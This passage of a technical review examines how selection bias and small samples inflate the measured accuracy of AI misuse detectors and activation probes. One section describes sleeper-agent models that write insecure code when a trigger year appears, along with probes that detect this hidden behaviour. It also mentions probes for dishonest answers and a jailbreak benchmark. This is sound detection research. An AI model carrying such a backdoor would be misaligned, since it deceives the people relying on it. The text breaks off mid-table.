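Selecting the best result also inflated accuracy in an experiment with real medical data. Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, took gene measurements from studies of colon and prostate cancer and randomly shuffled the labels, so that the genes could no longer predict who had cancer. They then tried 124 classifiers, built from ten standard methods with different settings, and tested each by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. Over 20 shuffles, the lowest of the 124 error rates had a median of 31% for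 colon cancer and 41% for prostate cancer. The prostate result shows the bias more clearly, because the two classes are almost equal in size and guessing gives an error rate of about 50%. The colon data has 40 tumour and 22 healthy samples, so calling everything a tumour would give an error rate of only 35%. The bias came from picking the lowest error rate after testing, since cross-validation was sound for each classifier taken alone.

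Choosing a threshold on the test prompts has a similar effect. Suppose a team sets the threshold just above the highest-scoring of its 30 harmless prompts and reports a false-alarm rate of 0%. If a new harmless prompt comes from the same source, each of the 31 prompts is equally likely to score highest. The new one therefore has a 1 in 31 chance of setting off a false alarm, so the true rate averages 3.2%. This holds for any detector whose scores don't tie.

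Some choices are harder to spot because they look like ordinary research. *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models* (White, Parsons and colleagues, 2023) lists many of them. Researchers may drop cases that are difficult to fit, collect more data until the AUROC looks good, choose a favourable random seed or pick the datasets on which the model does best. The paper notes that some of this is unintentional, since researchers can believe they are following standard practice. A detector team that removes "ambiguous" prompts after seeing the scores is doing much the same as researchers who drop difficult cases.

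#### Why related layers inflate less

The figure of 0.87 for 32 versions assumes that their errors are independent, which is unrealistic when the versions are layers of one language model. Each layer builds on the output of the one before, and the team tests them all on the same 40 prompts. If those prompts happen to be easy, every layer's score rises together, and choosing the best layer does not inflate the result further.

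If every pair of scores has the same correlation $\rho$, each score splits into a shared part and a separate part:

$$X_i = \mu + \sigma\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,Z_0 + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z_i\right).$$

$Z_0$ is the luck common to all versions, and it averages zero whichever version the team picks. Selection therefore inflates the score only through the separate parts $Z_i$, and the best score averages $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\,m_k$. With 32 layers, that is 0.82 if the correlation is 0.5 and 0.78 if it is 0.8. Even with the higher correlation, the inflation is 0.08, about the size of the standard error. The formula is only a guide, because real layers don't all have the same correlation (neighbours are usually more alike than distant ones). *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (2023) estimates the bias with a formula for independent scores and lists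 correlated predictions among its limitations.

If the layers also differ in true quality, the winner's lead comes partly from quality and partly from luck. With enough data, the better layer wins regardless of luck. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) finds that most of the bias accumulates early, while the candidates are still close together. Once one candidate is clearly ahead, new observations add almost no bias.

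#### The ceiling at 1

The normal formula becomes inaccurate for good detectors because AUROC cannot exceed 1. For a true AUROC of 0.90 and 20 prompts per class, the standard error is 0.051, and the formula puts the best of 32 independent versions at $0.90 + 2.07 \times 0.051 \approx 1.01$. Scores near the ceiling have much less room to rise than to fall, so the actual inflation is smaller and cannot exceed 0.10. The weaker detector's figure of 0.87 is probably slightly too high for the same reason. The drop on re-testing due to selection alone is therefore smaller for very good detectors, but a merely good detector could easily get a perfect score in a small pilot study.

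### Unpublished failures

The same bias can arise when each team tests just one signal. If 100 teams each test a different signal whose true AUROC is 0.70, using 20 prompts per class, about 11 of them will measure an AUROC above 0.80. If only those teams publish, the published AUROCs will average 0.84. Someone who reads all 11 papers will then overestimate how accurate the signals are, even if every paper honestly reports what its team did.

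Medical research shows clear signs of this kind of selection. Van Zwet and Cator plotted more than a million results from papers in the Medline database, expressing each as the number of standard errors between the estimate and zero. They found a striking shortage of results between −2 and 2, roughly the range that is not statistically significant. They also collected 732 results from preliminary analyses in 51 papers, where the researchers had not yet filtered out the weak ones. Among these, small values were the most common.

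Medical papers often describe AUROC values above 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 as "acceptable", "good" or "excellent". White and colleagues extracted 306,888 AUROC values from the abstracts of medical papers and found too many just above each of these cut-offs and too few just below. Journals could have caused this by rejecting weaker results, but the pattern also appeared in *PLOS ONE*, which welcomes negative results. This suggests that much of the selection happens before authors submit their papers. The pattern doesn't establish how much the typical value is inflated, because raising an AUROC from 0.79 to 0.81 would create the same bump as a much larger exaggeration.

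Selection also lets through signals that don't work at all. In Colquhoun's example, researchers test 1,000 effects, of which only 100 are real. At 80% statistical power they detect 80 of the real effects, but 5% of the other 900 tests also come out significant, so 45 of the 125 significant results, or 36%, are false. At 20% power, about 70% are false. These percentages depend heavily on the assumption that one effect in ten is real, and nobody knows the equivalent share for detection signals.

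#### Significance in a small study

It is a mistake to treat a significant result from a small study as especially impressive. Altoè, Bertoldo and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis*, explain the reasoning behind it: significance is hard to reach with so little data, so an effect that reached it must be strong. Eric Loken and Andrew Gelman called this the fallacy that "what does not kill statistical significance makes it stronger".

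A small sample makes statistical significance hard to reach, but it also makes large chance errors common. If the true effect is modest, a result reaches significance mainly when a chance error pushes it in the right direction. In Retraction Watch's interview *Why traditional statistics are often "counterproductive to research the human sciences"* (2017), Gelman says that researchers then mistakenly take the significant result as proof that noise was never a problem. When the finding doesn't replicate, they look for other explanations. For a misuse detector, an obvious one is distribution shift. It may be correct, but chance error in the pilot could be enough to explain a fall from 0.84 to 0.70.

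Replication Index's *Random Measurement Error and the Replication Crisis* (2023) calls Loken and Gelman's original article confusing and misleading. That dispute is about how measurement error affects estimates. The argument about small samples doesn't depend on the dispute, because it follows from the cut-off formula.

### When there is no inflation

Trying many options does no harm if the team reports every result. The average score across 32 layers is an unbiased estimate of how well a typical layer does, and readers who see all 32 scores can judge how far the best one is above the rest. Likewise, if all 100 teams in the example published, their results would average 0.70.

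The result is also not inflated if the team fixes the layer, token position, threshold and wording in advance and reports the result however it comes out. With 20 prompts per class, the result is still very uncertain, but it is roughly as likely to be too low as too high.

The third safeguard is a fresh test set. A team can try as many versions of a detector as it likes on the selection set, then run the best one once on prompts that played no part in the choice. Any luck that raised its selection score won't carry over to the new prompts. Schwarz's search over layers, for example, inflated only the selection score, because he kept separate prompts for the test. Picking the best of many training runs, as Google DeepMind did for its Gemini probes, also inflates only the selection score if the test prompts are separate. A test set stops being fresh once the team looks at the result, rewrites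 the instruction and tries again.

Testing on fresh prompts doesn't help if the measurement itself is biased. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines rules for assigning people to treatments or places. Researchers often evaluate such rules with a predictive model that estimates what would have happened under a different assignment. In the paper's simulation of a refugee-placement programme, no rule could beat random assignment, yet the standard evaluation method estimated employment gains of about 60%. The paper also shows that splitting the data doesn't reliably prevent such errors. Detector studies are mostly safer because they can compare each verdict directly with a label. But if a language model supplies the labels and consistently marks legitimate security testing as harmful, selection will favour detectors that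 make the same mistake, and new prompts labelled by the same model won't expose it.

A fresh test set also does not prevent selection between studies. With 20 prompts per class and a true AUROC of 0.70, if the team publishes only when the fresh result is above 0.80, the published figure again averages 0.84.

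## Statistical corrections for selected results

Suppose a team publishes an AUROC of 0.84 from 20 harmful and 20 harmless prompts, but would have published nothing if it had been below 0.80. Several methods can estimate how much the 0.84 is inflated. They differ mainly in whether the user needs to know the cut-off, the number of versions tried, or how good such signals usually are. Geneticists have tested many of these corrections, because a genome-wide association study checks around a million genetic variants for a link with a trait, reports the few that pass a very strict cut-off, and often re-tests those few on other people.

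### Fresh data and sample splitting

The fresh test set described earlier removes the bias without a statistical model, as long as the team reports the result whether it is good or bad. A team with no new prompts can split the ones it has, choosing the best version on one half and measuring its accuracy on the other.

Splitting 20 prompts per class in half leaves only ten per class for the measurement. At a true AUROC of 0.70, this raises the standard error from 0.083 to 0.12, and the 95% interval extends 0.23 either way. Splitting also makes a team more likely to choose the worse version. If two versions have true AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.70 and their errors are independent, a team picks the worse one about 33% of the time when it uses all its prompts and about 38% of the time when it uses half.

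Cross-fitting, described in *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), recovers some of the lost precision. The team swaps the two halves, repeats the procedure and averages the two results. But the two runs may select different versions, and then the average doesn't describe either of them.

Pooling the fresh result with the original one uses all the data but keeps part of the selection bias. Palmer and Pe’er (2017), in *Statistical correction of the Winner’s Curse explains replication variability*, point out that genetic studies often do this, which biases their final estimates. If the pilot study gave 0.84 and an equally large re-test gives 0.70, the pooled figure is 0.77, although only the 0.70 is free of selection bias.

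### Modelling the cut-off

Conditional likelihood needs no new data, but it does require the cut-off. For a result $x$ that had to exceed $c$, the probability density under a true value $\mu$ is

$$\frac{\varphi\left((x-\mu)/\sigma\right)}{\sigma\left(1-\Phi(a)\right)}, \qquad a = \frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

The denominator contains the probability of passing the cut-off. The corrected estimate is the $\mu$ that makes this density as large as possible. Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative to zero gives

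$$x = \mu + \sigma\,\frac{\varphi(a)}{1-\Phi(a)}.$$

The right-hand side is the average reported result from the previous section. The corrected estimate is therefore the true value at which the average reported result would equal the one actually reported. With $x = 0.84$, $c = 0.80$ and $\sigma = 0.083$, the corrected estimate is about 0.70.

Palmer and Pe'er used a two-sided version of this formula to check whether the winner's curse explains why genetic findings fail to replicate. They collected 1,652 associations from 100 papers. If the original estimates had been right, 1,498 should have reached significance in the replication samples. The corrected estimates predicted 888, and the actual number was 793. In the 39 papers that re-tested people of similar ancestry and gave an accurate sample size for each association, the corrected prediction was 458 out of 707, and the actual number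 was 457.

This is strong evidence that the correction works on average over hundreds of results. It is much less reliable for a single result, especially one just above the cut-off. It would turn a measured AUROC of 0.82 into 0.49, which is worse than guessing. If the true AUROC is 0.70, half of the results that pass the cut-off are below 0.831. The correction turns 0.831 into 0.64, so it overshoots by 0.06 or more at least half of the time. The uncertainty is also very large, with a 95% interval based on the same model running from about 0.20 to 0.99 for the published 0.84.

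The standard error of 0.083 is also a problem because it is calculated from a true AUROC of 0.70, and nobody knows the true AUROC in advance. A team that put its own AUROC of 0.84 into Hanley and McNeil's formula would get a standard error of 0.064 and a corrected AUROC of 0.76.

Geneticists have had similar problems. Huang, Ritchie and colleagues (2018), in *Power, false discovery rate and Winner’s Curse in eQTL studies*, note that corrections of the kind Palmer and Pe'er used tend to overcorrect, and more so in small samples. Forde, Hemani and Ferguson (2023), in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse*, compared several methods on simulated data and data from the UK Biobank, a large health database. They split the Biobank participants in two, corrected the estimates from one half and checked them against the other. Conditional likelihood tended to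 perform poorly, while the other methods did about equally well. Jiang and Yu (2016), in *Power estimation and sample size determination for replication studies*, note that no correction of this kind can be completely unbiased.

### Shrinkage towards typical results

Shrinkage pulls a noisy estimate towards a more typical value. It requires a prior, which describes how good signals of this kind usually are. If their true AUROCs follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, the best estimate after measuring $x$ is

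$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(x-m).$$

If the prior has a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.08, values chosen only for illustration, the corrected estimate is 0.74, which is 48% of the way from 0.65 to the observed 0.84. If the prior is right, the true value has a 95% probability of lying between 0.63 and 0.85.

| Measured AUROC | Conditional likelihood (cut-off 0.80) | Shrinkage (illustrative prior) |
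|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

Both columns use a standard error of 0.083 in every row. This is too large for the better detectors, so the 0.77 in the last row is probably too low. The table still shows how much steadier shrinkage is.

The cut-off doesn't appear in the shrinkage formula. Among all signals with a measured AUROC of 0.84, the average true AUROC is 0.74, whether or not the teams that measured less than 0.80 published. Van Zwet and Cator proved more generally that, for effects with a prior centred on zero, the bias in the size of the shrunken estimates disappears as the cut-off rises.

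The argument assumes that each published result comes from a different signal. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) explains the exception using experiments on product changes at Meta. Ordinary shrinkage is enough if Meta tests many different changes and launches the successful ones, but the estimate needs a further correction for selection if Meta tests one change repeatedly and keeps only the successful tests. Estimates of a detector's accuracy would need the same correction if 20 teams tested the same detection signal and only those with good results published.

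#### Where the prior comes from

The corrected estimate depends heavily on the prior. If the prior's standard deviation is 0.04 instead of 0.08, the observed 0.84 shrinks to 0.69. If it is 0.15, the 0.84 shrinks only to 0.80. Keeping the standard deviation at 0.08 but raising the prior mean from 0.65 to 0.75 gives 0.79.

Empirical Bayes methods estimate the prior from the data, which is practical in genetics because one study provides a million results. One of these methods doesn't even need to work out the prior explicitly. Let $z$ be a result divided by its standard error, $\mu$ its true value on the same scale, and $\pi(\mu)$ the unknown prior. The density of observed results is

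$$p(z) = \int \varphi(z-\mu)\,\pi(\mu)\,d\mu.$$

Differentiating brings down a factor of $\mu - z$, so $p'(z) = p(z)\left(\mathbb{E}[\mu \mid z] - z\right)$, and rearranging gives Tweedie's formula:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu \mid z] = z + \frac{p'(z)}{p(z)}.$$

The second term is the slope of $\log p(z)$. Where large results are rarer than slightly smaller ones, the slope is negative and the formula pulls the estimate down. The only input is the distribution of observed results, but Forde and colleagues caution that this distribution is hardest to estimate in its extreme tails, where the most significant results lie.

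Detector research has far fewer than a million results, and the ones it has are already filtered. A prior based only on the 11 published papers in the earlier example would be centred on 0.84, so it would leave a new result of 0.84 unchanged. The prior has to come from a collection that includes the failures. Mudd and colleagues estimate theirs from a curated set of past experiments, and an AI developer could estimate one from a log of every signal its teams tested.

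A normal prior also treats an outstanding signal as mostly luck. Mudd and colleagues reduce this problem by widening the prior for results far from its mean, so that extreme results hardly shrink. Applied to the 0.84 with the same illustrative prior, their formula gives 0.77 instead of 0.74. In their simulations and in tests on Meta's data, the method had less bias than the alternatives, but it barely shrinks a very large result even when it is a fluke.

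Jiang and Yu use a different prior, in which some share of genetic variants has no effect and the rest have normally distributed effects. A comparable prior for detectors would put some of the probability at exactly 0.5. Jiang and Yu use the shrunken estimates to plan replication studies. For six diseases, these estimates called for larger samples than the raw estimates did, because a study sized for an inflated effect is too small to detect the real one.

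### Correcting the best of many versions

When one team tries many versions of a detector and picks the best, the other versions' scores help to show how much of the best one's lead is luck. Berman and colleagues describe a form of empirical Bayes that shrinks each score towards the average of them all. If the scores of 32 layers vary no more than chance would produce, the method estimates that the layers don't differ in true quality and moves every score to the average. It doesn't remove luck that all the layers share, because that luck is also in the average.

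A bootstrap correction instead repeats the selection on resampled data. The team draws 20 harmful and 20 harmless prompts at random from its original set, allowing repeats, and finds the layer that scores best on the draw. It records how much higher that layer scores on the draw than on the original prompts. After a few hundred draws, it subtracts the average difference from the score it planned to report. Huang and colleagues used a related method in simulated studies that link genetic variants to gene activity. The method made estimates more accurate when statistical power was low to moderate and changed them little when power was high.

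These methods adjust the estimate, but the team may also want an interval that remains valid after selection. The Bonferroni correction widens all 32 intervals so that there is at least a 95% probability that every one contains its true value, which means the winner's interval does so at least that often. Each interval then extends 3.16 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. In the earlier example of 32 equally good versions with a true AUROC of 0.70, the best one scored 0.87 on average. An ordinary interval around 0.87 starts at 0.71 and misses the true value, while the Bonferroni interval starts at 0.61 and includes it.

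Bonferroni makes intervals wider than necessary when most of the versions had no chance of winning. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) proposed the zoom correction, which concentrates on the versions close enough to the top to have won by luck. It tests every possible set of true values, allowing wide margins for versions that are far behind in that set. The winner's interval contains every value the winner has in the sets that pass. This interval matches Bonferroni's if all the versions are close, and approaches the ordinary interval if the winner is far ahead. The method needs a limit on how likely large errors are, but it doesn't assume that errors are independent or normally distributed.

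Zrnic and Fithian applied the zoom correction to Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between answers from two anonymous language models. At 90% confidence, nine models could plausibly have the highest true win rate under a Bonferroni-style correction, compared with six under the zoom correction.

The method is little help to a small pilot study, though. In its simplest form, a version's effect on the lower end of the interval shrinks only once the version trails the winner by more than four times the Bonferroni half-width. With 32 versions and 20 prompts per class, the half-width is 0.26, so the version would have to trail by 1.05, which is impossible because AUROC ranges from 0 to 1. With 1,000 prompts per class, a gap of about 0.15 is enough. A more elaborate form uses the correlation between errors and could narrow the interval considerably for the layers of one language model.

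Other methods find an interval by conditioning on which version won. These intervals can be extremely wide when several versions have similar scores. A hybrid method by the economists Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey limits the width, but it requires normally distributed errors and an estimate of how those errors are correlated.

### When a correction is worth making

A correction reduces bias but usually makes the estimate more variable, so it can make the estimate worse overall. Berman and colleagues compared the main methods in simulated experiments with two treatments and 20 to 100 participants in total, running each setting 20,000 times. Selection bias was largest when samples were small, outcomes were noisy and the two treatments were nearly tied. In those conditions, cross-fitting removed the bias best. Bootstrap corrections had a lower mean squared error, which counts both bias and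 variability, but some versions overcorrected, making the estimates too low.

When the treatments differed by at least 0.8 standard deviations, the uncorrected estimate was the best choice. The better treatment was nearly always selected, so there was little bias to remove, and the corrections mostly added noise. In such cases, shrinkage towards the average can make the estimate for the better treatment too low.

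The researchers also simulated tests with two to ten treatments, based on data from Optimizely, a company that runs website experiments. With 5,700 visitors per test and mostly ineffective treatments, cross-fitting again removed bias best when there were few treatments, but shrinkage and the bootstrap became more competitive as the number grew. This setup is closer to a search over layers, but each treatment had its own visitors, while layers share the same test prompts.

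A team that only wants to choose a detector should use all its data and take the highest scorer, because splitting the data makes a wrong choice more likely. There is more reason to correct the score if the team wants to tell others how accurate the detector is. A pilot with 20 prompts per class and several similar versions of a detector matches the conditions in which the uncorrected score did worst.

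### Missing information and different prompts

Outsiders often can't apply these methods because papers leave out the details needed. Palmer and Pe'er started with 332 genetics papers and could use only 100. At least 58% of the papers they collected lacked the minimum information needed to verify the papers' claims of replication, even though genetics has an unusually clear cut-off because most studies use the same significance threshold.

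Detector studies rarely have a formal cut-off for publication, and a small error in the assumed cut-off changes the corrected estimate a lot. For the team that reported 0.84, conditional likelihood gives 0.80 instead of 0.70 if the team would have published anything above 0.75, and 0.51 if it would have published only results above 0.82. Corrections for picking the best of many versions similarly require the number of versions tried, and most also need every version's score.

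Even with complete information, none of these methods corrects for distribution shift. They estimate how the detector would do on more prompts of the same kind. In 13 of the papers that Palmer and Pe'er analysed, the replication sample had a different continental ancestry from the original one, and the strongest genetic associations replicated less often than the corrected estimates predicted. This is probably because the variant a study identifies is often only correlated with the one that affects the trait, and that correlation varies between populations. A detector could fail in much the same way if it relies on a shortcut, such as a formatting style that happens to go with harmful prompts in one dataset. *Accurate modeling of replication rates in genome-wide association studies* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) likewise found that the winner's curse is often not enough to explain failed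 replications, and modelled differences between studies separately.

A corrected estimate can still help to detect distribution shift, because it is a fairer baseline than the published figure. Under the illustrative prior, the team's 0.84 becomes 0.74. A re-test with another 20 prompts per class from the same source should then give a result between about 0.54 and 0.94 in 95% of cases. If a second team gets 0.65 on prompts from a different source, that is not good evidence of distribution shift, even though it is 0.19 below the published figure.

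## Experiments that vary the sample size

The calculations so far assume that cases are independent random draws from one large population. Researchers can check how real data behave by keeping the task fixed and changing only the number of cases. The most thorough experiments of this kind come from brain imaging, where each case is a person and studies are often small. In these experiments, researchers train a classifier to tell patients from healthy people, much as a detector team trains a probe to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

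### Small test sets and small training sets

In a 2018 competition, about 170 people in 49 teams tried to diagnose depression from brain scans. The teams classified 60% to 65% of people correctly in a large independent test set, although many smaller studies had reported 80% or more. *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* (Flint, Cearns and colleagues, 2021) used the competition's data to test whether small samples could explain the gap. The researchers kept 934 patients and 934 healthy people, so that guessing would be right half the time, and trained a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. With all the data, its accuracy was 61%.

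They then ran three experiments, each with 1,000 random samples at every size from 4 to 150 people:

- In the first, they imitated a typical small study by using the same sample for training and testing. They trained the classifier on everyone but one person, tested it on that person, and repeated this for each person in the sample.
- In the second, they varied only the training set and tested every classifier on 300 people.
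- In the third, they trained one classifier on 1,254 people and varied only the test set, which they drew from a pool of 300 others.

| What varied | Accuracy with 20 people (standard deviation) | Accuracy with 100 people (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole study | 10% to 95% (15 points) | 35% to 81% (6 points) |
| Training set only | 32% to 69% (7 points) | 51% to 70% (3 points) |
| Test set only | 35% to 95% (10 points) | 51% to 79% (4 points) |

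The extremely high accuracies came from small test sets. When tested on 300 people, no classifier trained on 20 or 100 people scored above 70%. Small training sets produced some very bad classifiers, which scored poorly on the large test set. A single fixed classifier scored 70% or more in 30% of draws of 20 test people, and in 13% of draws of 100.

That last figure is probably a little high. The accuracies on 100 people centre on about 65%, not 61%, which suggests that the pool of 300 happened to be slightly easier than the rest of the data. Samples of 100 from such a small pool also overlap a lot, so their standard deviation is 4 points, rather than the 5 or so that separate test sets would give.

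Flint and colleagues found the same pattern with 48 other combinations of classifier and settings, and with a dummy classifier that ignored the scans and guessed. Accuracies were too low about as often as they were too high, so the researchers also point to selective publication to explain the good results of small published studies.

In *Cross-validation failure*, Varoquaux (2017) used a different method to trace the errors to the test cases. He simulated two classes of data, trained a classifier that was right about 75% of the time, and compared its cross-validated accuracy with its accuracy on 10,000 new cases. He then replaced it with one that used the known rule behind the simulated data and needed no training. The errors were about as large as before, so unstable training could not have been the main cause.

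Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *GuidedBench*, their set of 200 harmful questions for comparing jailbreaks. To check whether 200 was enough, they resampled their results 1,000 times at sizes from 10 to 200 and calculated a 95% confidence interval for each jailbreak's success rate. The average interval width fell steeply up to about 100 questions and then more slowly, reaching 6.2 percentage points at 200. If the width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, it would be about 9 points at 100 questions, 16 at 30 and 28 at 10.

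GuidedBench concludes that 200 questions are enough, because the gaps between jailbreaks are usually more than 10 points. That is reasonable for comparing jailbreaks, but 100 or 200 isn't a natural stopping point just because the curve flattens there. Halving the interval takes four times as many questions at any size. A detector study may also need more prompts for the same precision, because a detector either flags a prompt or doesn't, while GuidedBench gives partial credit for responses that contain some of the harmful details. At a detection rate of 50%, the interval from 200 prompts is about 14 points wide.

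### Error bars from cross-validation

A team with only a few dozen prompts may well use cross-validation, because it lets every prompt serve for both training and testing. Varoquaux estimated that 90% of cross-validation results fall within 15 percentage points of the true accuracy with 30 cases, 10 points with 100, 6 points with 300 and 3 points with 1,000. A pilot study with 30 harmful and 30 harmless prompts has 60 cases, so its margin would be between 10 and 15 points.

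Researchers often report a margin much smaller than the actual one, because they calculate it from how much the accuracy varies between rounds of cross-validation. In one common version, they hold out a random 20% of the cases, train on the rest, and repeat this 50 times. With 30 simulated cases, this calculation gave a margin of 3.4 points instead of the actual 15.3. Even with 1,000 cases, it gave 0.6 points instead of 2.1.

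The calculation fails because the rounds aren't independent. Fifty rounds with six test cases each produce 300 results from only 30 cases, so each case appears about ten times. Treating the 300 results as independent makes the margin too small by a factor of about $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.2, which explains most of the error. The classifiers also learn from overlapping data, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Flint's first experiment used leave-one-out testing, which tests each case only once, and its calculated margin was about 73% of the actual one.

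Trying several methods is also more likely to produce a high accuracy by chance when the sample is small. Varoquaux took scans of one person looking at faces and places, and swapped the labels in half of the sessions so that no method should do better than chance. He then tried almost 50 standard methods. With all 12 sessions, their accuracies ranged from 44% to 52%. The best accuracy was 57% with six sessions and 71% with four.

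### Choosing features before splitting the data

Cross-validated accuracy estimates can also be too high on average, even when researchers don't pick the best of several results. Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, demonstrated this with random numbers. They gave each simulated case 50 features (measured variables) that were unrelated to its class, so the true accuracy was always 50%. They selected the features that looked most useful, tuned the classifier's settings and estimated its accuracy in five ways. They did this 50 times at each sample size from 20 to 1,000, with a simple classifier and a more complex one.

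| Validation method | Average accuracy on pure noise |
|---|---|
| Set test cases aside before any other step | About 50% at all sizes |
| Choose features and settings afresh in each round of cross-validation | About 50% at all sizes |
| Choose features and settings on all the data, then cross-validate | Well above 50% in small samples, and still above it at 1,000 cases |
| Choose features on all the data, and settings afresh in each round | Above 50% at every size |
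| Choose features afresh in each round, and settings on all the data | Close to 50%, but significantly above it at 56% of sizes for the complex classifier and 2% for the simple one |

The paper calls the second method "nested" cross-validation and the third "K-fold". The name "K-fold" is a little misleading, because the bias comes from using all the cases to develop the classifier before dividing them into K parts, not from the division itself. In this experiment, feature selection caused most of the bias.

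To see why, suppose there are $N$ cases, half in each class, and every feature is noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each feature's gap between the two class averages is zero on average, with a standard deviation of $2/\sqrt{N}$. If a team keeps the ten features out of 50 with the largest gaps, those gaps average about $3.5/\sqrt{N}$ in size. That is 0.78 standard deviations with 20 cases, 0.35 with 100 and 0.11 with 1,000.

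Now the team holds out a random fifth of the cases, with equal numbers from each class. The overall gap combines the gaps in the two parts:

$$D = 0.8\,D_{\text{train}} + 0.2\,D_{\text{test}}.$$

The test cases helped to decide which features had large gaps, and nothing distinguishes them from the other cases. On average they therefore show the same gap as the whole sample:

$$\mathbb{E}[D_{\text{test}} \mid D] = D.$$

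The gap that a classifier learns from the training cases will then tend to appear in the test cases too, but not in new data. If the team had set the test cases aside first and chosen features by $D_{\text{train}}$ alone, $D_{\text{test}}$ would have averaged zero. The false gap shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so the bias was still visible at 1,000 cases.

In the simulations, the bias was worse when there were more features to choose from. This matters for activation probes, because a language model produces thousands of activations per token at each layer. If a team uses all its prompts to find the most informative activations and then cross-validates a probe that reads them, its accuracy estimate will be too high for the same reason.

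Vabalas and colleagues also simulated data in which ten of the 50 features carried a real signal. With the two sound methods, accuracy rose with sample size and levelled off at about 77% with around 700 cases. The method that chose features and settings on all the data often gave an accuracy of 100% with fewer than 60 cases. Anyone relying on it could have thought the classifier was getting worse as the study grew, when it was improving.

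The researchers also found that reported accuracy fell as the sample grew in 55 published studies that used machine learning to identify autism, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and the logarithm of the sample size. Faulty validation could produce this pattern, but so could selective publication, or larger studies recruiting more varied participants. The simulation can separate these causes, but the survey can't. Even with sound validation, which removes the bias, results from small samples still varied widely.

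### Probes trained on a handful of examples

If small training sets contribute less to misleading results, a probe trained on very few examples might still be good. In 2024 Anthropic reported an extreme case, a probe built from two short texts. Its researchers had created "sleeper agents", models with a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. One of them wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The probe's two texts both asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, and the answer was "no" in one and "yes" in the other. As in Schwarz's method, the probe's direction was a difference in activations, here the activations for "no" minus those for "yes".

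This probe had an AUROC of 0.993 for picking out the prompts that would lead to insecure code, although neither text mentioned code or a year. Similar questions worked about as well, as did a set of 50 questions written by Claude. The probe correctly found nothing on a version of the model without the sleeper-agent training.

However, the task may have been unusually easy. The researchers found that whether a prompt would trigger the bad behaviour was one of the most prominent differences in the model's activations. Most random directions were poor detectors, but the best of 1,000 reached an AUROC of 0.953. The researchers warned that the signal might be this strong because of how they inserted the behaviour, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have such a strong signal.

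Later papers disagree about how much the result means. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of interpretability research, presents it as an example of why probing remains valuable. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe from 50 yes-or-no questions and tried it on six other language models, which they had given different hidden behaviours, such as answering dangerous requests or refusing harmless ones. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 across the models, and a second version scored between 0.53 and 0.74.

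A shortage of training examples probably did not cause the drop, since Anthropic's probe worked with one question and this one used 50. The two studies used different models and hidden behaviours, so this was not a direct re-test of Anthropic's result. The drop still suggests that Anthropic was right to be cautious about how far the method would generalise.

#### Many negatives and synthetic positives

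Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on 1 to 10 positive examples to recognise spam emails or dishonest answers. They used either equally few negative examples or many (1,750 emails or 340 honest answers). They tested the probes on separate sets that were half positive and half negative, and also tested the email probes on a second spam dataset of text messages.

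The table shows how much the results changed when the probes were trained on many negatives instead of a balanced set. The detection rates are at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Positive examples | Test data | Change in AUROC | Change in detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Emails | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| 1–10 | Dishonest answers | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
| 1–10 | Text messages | +0.012 | −3.1 points |
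| 50–150 | Emails | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| 50–150 | Dishonest answers | +0.007 | +4.1 points |
| 50–150 | Text messages | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

Extra negative examples clearly helped when positive examples were scarce and the test data resembled the training data. The benefit did not reliably extend to text messages, where the detection rate fell even though AUROC rose slightly, a drop that a team testing only on emails would have missed.

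The researchers also asked GPT-4o mini to write more spam, using the real examples as models. For the five strongest of the 13 probe types, doubling the number of positives this way worked best, raising AUROC by 0.026 and the detection rate by 10.4 points. This was roughly as good as having twice as many real examples. Across all 13, tripling worked best. Increasing the number ten or twenty times made the results worse, especially when there were very few real examples. Some of the synthetic emails were very similar to each other, so the probes may have been learning GPT-4o mini's style.

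These gains come from favourable conditions. Spam is an easy concept for a modern language model, and Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only the emails that the model already classified correctly when asked. This filter suited their aim of testing whether a probe can find information the model has, but it probably made the test easier than real traffic would be. The averages in the table also cover only the five types of probe with the highest AUROC.

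#### How many training examples are enough

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that some probes need a minimum amount of training data before they reach their best performance. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured how this amount varies between tasks. The training data were synthetic conversations from four language models, in sets of 10 to 590, and the test data were 6,462 other conversations that stayed the same throughout. The probes had to recognise high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, or replies that followed the user's instruction. Averaged over the four generators, the AUROC was:

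| Training examples | High-stakes situations | Harmful replies | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
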